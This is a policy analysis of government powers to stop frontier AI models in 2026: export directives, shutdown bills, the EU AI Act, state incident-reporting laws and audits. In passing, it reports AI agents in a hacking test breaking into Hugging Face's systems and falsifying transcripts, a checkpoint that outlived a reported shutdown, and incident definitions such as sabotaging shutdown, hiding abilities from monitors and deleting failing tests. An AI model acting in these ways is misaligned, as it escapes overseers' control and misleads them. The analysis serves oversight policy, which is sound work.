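In July 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its agents. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already in use. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials relied on export controls, which Congress designed mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. Lawmakers have proposed powers specifically for AI, and the European Union already has such a power.

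### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon's researchers soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call on another subject with White House officials. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

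On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. The formal letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m. that day.

Accounts differ on how long the company had to comply. Herrera and Nolan cite a source familiar with Anthropic who described a 90-minute deadline that came before the export controls. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also gives 90 minutes, citing a person close to the company. But Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately. These accounts are consistent if the 90 minutes applied to the earlier demand. Either way, Anthropic had no time to build a fix, because the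 new classifier took about two weeks.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, but it did not order a shutdown. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, since an internet address can only suggest where someone is. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to comply at once was to block everyone.

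Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

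Anthropic's later tests supported its point about other models, but officials had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The bypass may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

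### An untested legal theory

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, an unpublished notice that tells a company it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No earlier letter, however, had covered every foreign national in the world.

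*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

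Both grounds have problems. Fable's customers never receive a copy of the model, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that authority in June. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered people from every country. Mayer Brown's lawyers, however, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

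Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter might also conflict with constitutional free speech protections, because courts have sometimes treated published computer code as speech.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a startup that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The government could therefore issue a similar directive again, and a developer would still not know whether it was lawful.

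### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the more dangerous model. Fable 5, the subject of the reported bypass, stayed offline, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards to begin with. The government apparently cared more about who could use a model than about what safeguards it had.

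On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, writing that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), but he did not explain how officials had measured it.

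By then CAISI had tested the new classifier, and Anthropic had promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments built on existing work, and Anthropic presented them as voluntary. But the government had a lot of leverage because Anthropic's best product was off the market during the negotiations. The safeguards that ended the ban fell well short of the unbreakable ones officials had reportedly demanded.

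### California, the European Union and China

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from training a covered model until they were able to carry out a "full shutdown". Covered models were mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version the developer controlled. Developers would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

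Copies outside the developer's control were exempt, so publishing a model's weights would not have broken the rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller models used in sensitive settings could be just as dangerous.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company, and it can make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

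This power covers the EU market, so a company could comply by blocking customers in the EU while still serving everyone else. That is easier than checking each user's nationality, because the restriction depends on where the company offers its model. The law also exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that regulators could use this power to stop an internal experiment like OpenAI's in July.

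China's general emergency system covers AI accidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines divide emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

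The guidelines recommend automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, but they are not binding. The binding rules are the Interim Measures of 2023, which require certain public services to register and pass a security assessment before release. Under Article 21, regulators can order a company to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The measures cover services offered to the public, so they are a poor fit for a dangerous model that a lab uses only internally.

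### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced the bill just after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, but the sponsors had not drafted it in response. The sponsor's copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a print date of 13 July, a week before anyone connected the break-in with OpenAI.

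The Act would apply to a company that operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, offers that system to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

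Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more answers or actions;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not define "shut down" or mention halting training. It also directs the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies might have to be ready to use these measures when there is credible evidence of a risk, before any incident.

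An emergency order needs more than a risk. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes it as a power for certain emergencies, and the bill defines those as "covered incidents". The Secretary must determine that one has already occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it;
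- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown controls;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition of loss of control is so broad that it might cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear to pass. OpenAI's monitors routinely look for such behaviour. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

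A company that receives an order must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did), notify users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar means. The preservation requirement is useful because a company in a hurry might delete evidence.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. A company that used the full 48 hours could wait a week for a decision from the official who issued the order. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

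The Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its general rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company with $500 million in annual revenue from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order would be almost fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to step in, and for a very large developer this may matter more than the fine.

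The text does not require drills, so a company would have to maintain a shutdown capability but would not have to show that it works across all its servers and cloud partners. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, which could recommend drills. Without them, a company might not discover that part of its system had failed to stop until an audit after an order.

### Applying the Act to July

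OpenAI would almost certainly qualify as a covered company, but it is doubtful whether the Act would have applied to the July incident. The Act defines a covered company by the technology it makes available to others, and the research prototype behind most of the break-in was never for sale. On one reading, OpenAI qualifies because of its commercial models and must then be able to shut down all its large systems. A narrower reading would exclude the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is easier to bring under the Act because it went on general sale two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

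A bigger obstacle is that the Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured hacking test. The government could reply that the test effectively ended when the agents attacked a real company. This argument is reasonable, and the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could argue that everything an agent does during an official test is exempt. The exclusion may be meant to protect labs that deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would protect those labs without exempting a break-in.

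The message board that agents built in May might be easier to cover, because it first appeared during training rather than testing. It was also much less alarming at the time.

Even if the Act had applied, an order would have come too late to prevent the attack, because neither officials nor OpenAI knew in time that anything was wrong. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, the day after it began to stop the test. The Act would then have given it 15 days, until 4 August, to report the incident.

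The Act could have helped more with verifying the shutdown. OpenAI's staff reported a complete shutdown six days before they stopped the last known checkpoint. If an order had been in force, OpenAI would have had to confirm the shutdown to the government, and officials would have had to check it. An inspector with access to the company's servers might have found that checkpoint sooner.

### Proposals for earlier intervention

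Other proposals would let the government act before an incident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or author | Main difference | Status on 4 December 2026 |
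|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

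The MONITOR Act would give the government the most control over releases. A developer would need permission for each advanced model, so officials could withhold it without proving that something had gone wrong. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, since it had asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 preview and cleared Mythos's return one group at a time. A licensing law could at least set deadlines and published criteria, which the informal arrangement lacked.

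The SAFE AI Act covers more than release decisions. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could learn of a problem like the one in July much earlier than an outside regulator. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

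The FRONTIER Act changed considerably after its introduction. The July version, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte with Trahan among its original co-sponsors, would have set uniform national rules, partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revision drops the idea of overriding stronger state laws. But a separate draft by Senate negotiators, reported in September, combined an override of state AI laws with a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

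According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

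*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. For example, if Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the finding fell far short of a billion-dollar risk, so the draft would have prevented the June directive that took Fable offline. That might have been a good result in that case, but the test requires officials to show an imminent disaster of a particular size, and they may not have that evidence until it is too late to act.

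Amodei's November plan, still a proposal in early December, is stronger. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Blocking training matters because a model can do damage before it is released. The plan's waiting period between model generations would apply to every frontier lab, so none could gain an advantage by skipping it.

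The AI Kill Switch Act was also still pending. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers in the "lame duck" session, the last weeks before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then has to be reintroduced.

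### What the laws would add to existing practice

Labs already have many of the controls these laws would require. The laws would mainly change who can decide to use them and whether anyone checks the result.

| Power | What allows officials to act | What labs already do | What the power adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export directive | A national security concern | Withdraw models and tighten filters | A stop the developer opposes |
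| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No order needed; a standing duty | Pause training and lock weights | A legal duty to be able to stop all controlled copies |
| EU AI Act | Necessary to enforce the rules or address serious risk | Limit access by region or customer | An enforceable withdrawal from the EU market |
| China's Interim Measures | A serious or uncorrected violation | Filter answers and suspend services | A suspension imposed as a penalty |
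| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has occurred | Block accounts, roll back and shut down | An enforceable order, preserved evidence and an audit |
| FRONTIER Act | A model the regulator finds dangerous | Evaluate models and publish frameworks | A power to block a model |
| MONITOR Act | A request to release an advanced model | Preview models and invite government tests | A required approval |
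| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model, or capabilities growing too fast | Pause voluntarily | Evaluators on site and possible speed limits |
| Amodei's plan | Risky training | Delay training voluntarily | A power to block training and a common waiting period |

The technical part of complying with an order to shut down a commercial model should be manageable, since Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos within hours. Research systems are harder to shut down because staff first have to know which jobs to halt. A law that requires only an off switch for commercial services would add little to what labs can already do.

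### The risk of a wrong order

A government can also stop a model that it should have left alone. The harm depends on who was using the model and whether they had a substitute. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion LegalTech's argument that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. Fable had been available for only three days, so either the company came to depend on it very quickly or it made the claim to persuade a court. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. A hospital or power company that had used a model for two years might suffer much more, especially if an order covered all of a developer's models.

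A precautionary shutdown makes sense when the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose that withdrawing a model for two weeks would cost its customers $300 million, and that a newly discovered bypass could lead to an attack causing $6 billion in damage. If the withdrawal would certainly prevent the attack, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 5% (300 ÷ 6,000). But if attackers could easily switch to another model, so that the withdrawal would prevent only one attack in ten, the chance would have to be above 50%.

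The most important question about the Fable bypass was therefore whether it gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it did not. Officials could have asked CAISI to run the same comparison before acting, perhaps while Anthropic blocked the technique or limited suspicious accounts. They may have had classified evidence that made waiting seem too dangerous, but the public cannot judge that because the government never published the order or its reasons.

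Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out abuse. Anthropic had already fought with the administration over military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused it of trying to control regulation for its own benefit. Just Security notes that this history led some people to suspect the government of targeting Anthropic. The government may also have had innocent reasons, since Anthropic had just made an unusually capable model generally available, and two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict one. That makes a simple grudge less likely, but a company that officials dislike still needs protection from a power they can use without a published test.

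A competitor could also misuse such a power by reporting a minor flaw in a rival's model as an emergency. There is little reason to suspect Amazon of this, since it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. But the next report could come from a company with more to gain from a rival's shutdown.

### The case for an outside decision-maker

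The strongest reason to let someone outside the lab order a shutdown is that the lab bears the losses from stopping, while other people bear much of the risk of continuing. Each company was judging its own products when OpenAI let a test continue after the June alert and when Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, though both decisions may be defensible.

A government can also impose a rule on every company, which no single lab can do. If each company is afraid to stop while the others continue, such a rule removes that reason not to stop. The June directive instead stopped only one company and left its competitors free to sell similar models. Amodei's waiting period and the SAFE AI Act's possible speed limits make better use of a government's power to bind all companies, although neither would apply to developers in other countries without their governments' cooperation.

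The labs accept at least part of this argument. Anthropic's statement on the night of the directive supported a government power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Much of the dispute is therefore about the conditions for using that power. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that it is still dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified.

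The proposals differ on who should decide. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the power to Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency knows about attacks on critical infrastructure. The three newer proposals give it to Commerce, which already has CAISI's testers but also sent the June letter. Moving the power between departments would do little to prevent abuse, since the president can usually remove the head of either. An independent court would be a better check, provided it could act within days. If Legion's case had continued, the order Legion was challenging would have ended before most courts could have ruled.

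An automatic expiry date would limit the damage from a mistaken order without making officials wait for proof. For example, an order could lapse after seven days unless a judge who had seen the technical evidence agreed to extend it. The government could still act within hours on a credible warning, and the developer would not have to negotiate indefinitely for its product's return. The June directive had no expiry date, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't have one either.

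## Audits and incident reports required by law

Some laws already require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has passed one that will also require an independent audit every year. Most of the shutdown powers that American lawmakers have proposed still exist only in bills.

A law can require a developer to publish a plan, to follow it, or to let an outsider check whether it did. A developer that only has to publish a plan can ignore it in private. If it must also follow the plan, the state can penalise a breach, but officials still rely largely on the developer to find out about one. An audit gives them another source of information.

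| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plan goes to regulators, with a public summary where necessary |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the Code |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | Outside tests of models, with exceptions |
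| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | Disputed, because of a research exemption |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
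| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Plans that developers must follow

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how they respond to incidents. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to involve any.

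The company must then comply with its own framework or face a penalty, so promises that used to be voluntary become legally binding. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, critics said that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. If that framework was the one OpenAI had published under the law, the dispute was about a legal duty as well as a promise.

But SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the company. It sets no capability threshold and never requires a halt. A company can also loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty to keep promises makes ambitious ones riskier, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones, because a rule that only says what a company "may" do is hard to break. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment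 to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's text but creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. The office can also write rules, including rules on what a company must disclose after an incident, so it could close some gaps without another statute.

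### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. It can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
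- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

This definition is surprisingly narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report it.

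It is also doubtful whether the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-documented incident of 2026, would fall under the main American reporting duties. Nobody has reported any deaths, injuries or damage close to a billion dollars, so only the deception clause could apply. There is some evidence of deception, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The exclusion for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small.

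If the OpenAI incident did qualify for mandatory reporting, the deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI disclosed it the day after connecting its agents with the break-in, well within California's 15 days and the 72 hours that New York will allow. A deadline could have mattered more for Google, which waited until September to disclose Gemini's break-ins. But Google could also argue that it did not have to report a harmless intrusion.

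In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

No state directly requires developers to monitor a model after release, and a developer that doesn't may never discover an incident. The framework must describe how the company identifies incidents, but again the company chooses the method. The public will also learn little, because incident reports are exempt from public-records laws and the states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California.

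### Reports on models inside the lab

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties that clearly covers a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

The summaries are confidential, and they are only as good as the assessments behind them. They are also too infrequent to help in an emergency. An episode like OpenAI's, which lasted about two months, could begin and end between two summaries. They would be more useful for slower changes, such as a lab gradually giving its agents more freedom. In California a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York's office has to agree to one.

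### The European Union's duties

The EU's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the models against theft, and to report serious incidents without undue delay.

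The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the Act by following it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories agree to write and follow a safety framework, give regulators a report on each model, and keep monitoring the model after release. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators after searching for them.

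Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These categories fit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face much better than the American ones do, because they can include a cyberattack that causes no deaths.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

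The July incidents have become the first test of these powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, wrote that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office, which enforces the rules for the European Commission, found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she didn't name the companies.

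On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests to the companies and was assessing their replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. OpenAI never meant to sell the research prototype, so the exemption seems to fit it. The exemption is also reasonable, since a law that treated every bad test result as a violation would discourage testing.

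The Commission could reply in at least three ways. It could argue that the exemption for unreleased models may no longer have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general sale when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. It could also argue that Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test that reaches another company's live systems. OpenAI could answer that "testing in real-world conditions" means planned trials, not accidents.

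The third reply is probably the best. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A developer has to assess the risks of the models it sells, and a test that goes badly wrong can be evidence that the developer misjudged them. On this argument, the Commission wouldn't need to regulate the test, but it would have to connect the failure to a model on the European market, which is easier for Sol than for the prototype.

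If the lawyers are right, the EU has large penalties but little authority over the internal work where the worst incidents of 2026 began. The American states have more authority over that work, but their penalties are small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million state fine would equal about ten minutes' revenue. A lawsuit by a state's attorney general could still seriously damage a company's reputation, and fines for several violations would add up, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

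### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Earlier drafts of New York's law included a third-party audit requirement, but negotiators dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required audits.

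The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that first passed one chamber requires large developers to hire an auditor with experience in frontier-model safety each year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Lawyers' summaries of the signed act describe the same main requirements.

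This is a true audit, because an outsider sees private evidence and the developer can't simply hide the result. Still, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no notes away. The state, too, receives only the redacted report.

A more important limit is that the auditor checks compliance with a framework the company wrote. A company whose framework contains no condition for halting a release could pass the audit without showing that it would halt one. The auditor's right of access also covers "materials", a word that suggests documents. An auditor could argue that attacking a live monitoring system or timing a shutdown was reasonably necessary, but the company could refuse, and the text wouldn't clearly settle the dispute.

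### How an audit could test the three practices

To audit staged releases, the auditor would list every decision to widen access during the year and compare the evidence available at the time with the criteria then in force. The criteria must be dated, because otherwise a lab could write them after seeing the results. Sampling works poorly when there are few decisions. If a lab made 40 decisions and broke its own rules in four, a random sample of ten would miss all four about 30% of the time. The auditor should therefore review every decision about the most capable models and sample only the rest.

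Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 would be a good case to audit, because it came about a week after the company wrote that it knew of no safeguards strong enough for such a release. An auditor could read that week's test results and find out what had changed. If the company had no written criteria for the release, the auditor could report that as a finding.

An auditor could test monitoring by planting cases that staff don't know about, using secret customer accounts and simulated attacks by the lab's own agents. The auditor would record whether the software raised an alert, whether a person understood it, and how long the response took. At OpenAI, this would show how often staff meet the company's expectation of pausing a severe case within 30 minutes.

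Planting more test cases gives a more precise estimate of the system's detection rate. If the system catches 80 of 100 planted cases, a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If it catches 16 of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one. The planted cases should also include new kinds of misuse every year.

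The auditor could test emergency stops by ordering a surprise drill in which staff return a deployed model to its previous version. To limit disruption to customers, the drill could use a model with little traffic or only some of the servers. The auditor would time the drill until every server involved, including those at cloud partners such as Amazon, had confirmed the change.

The auditor should also look for copies that staff missed, using records the shutdown team did not compile. Even a checkpoint with little traffic uses some chips, so comparing the list of stopped jobs with the record of chips in use might have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI's staff overlooked in July.

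### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, security and decision-making. Only the fourth level would let them rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

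Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them less reliant on the companies' statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors cannot yet rule out determined cheating, so the reliability of a clean report in the next few years will still depend partly on the company's honesty.

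The scale helps in judging the tests above. An auditor who reads only the release memos a company selects relies on the company's own statements. Interviews with staff and access to governance records make a disputed decision harder to hide. Planted tests and a surprise drill go further, because the company does not prepare the evidence they produce. But an auditor who ran these tests on a single product could still miss a dangerous research system, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation. The access they recommend includes model internals, training processes and records of how the company allocates computing power, which could reveal a forgotten checkpoint.

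Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They think a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Illinois requires only an annual audit, but labs release new models every few months, so the audit report could easily describe models they have since replaced. Brundage and colleagues propose full reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated checks in between.

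Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from mandatory audits. This is a reason for some caution about its recommendations, though the expertise to design audits is hard to find elsewhere.

### Reviews by invitation

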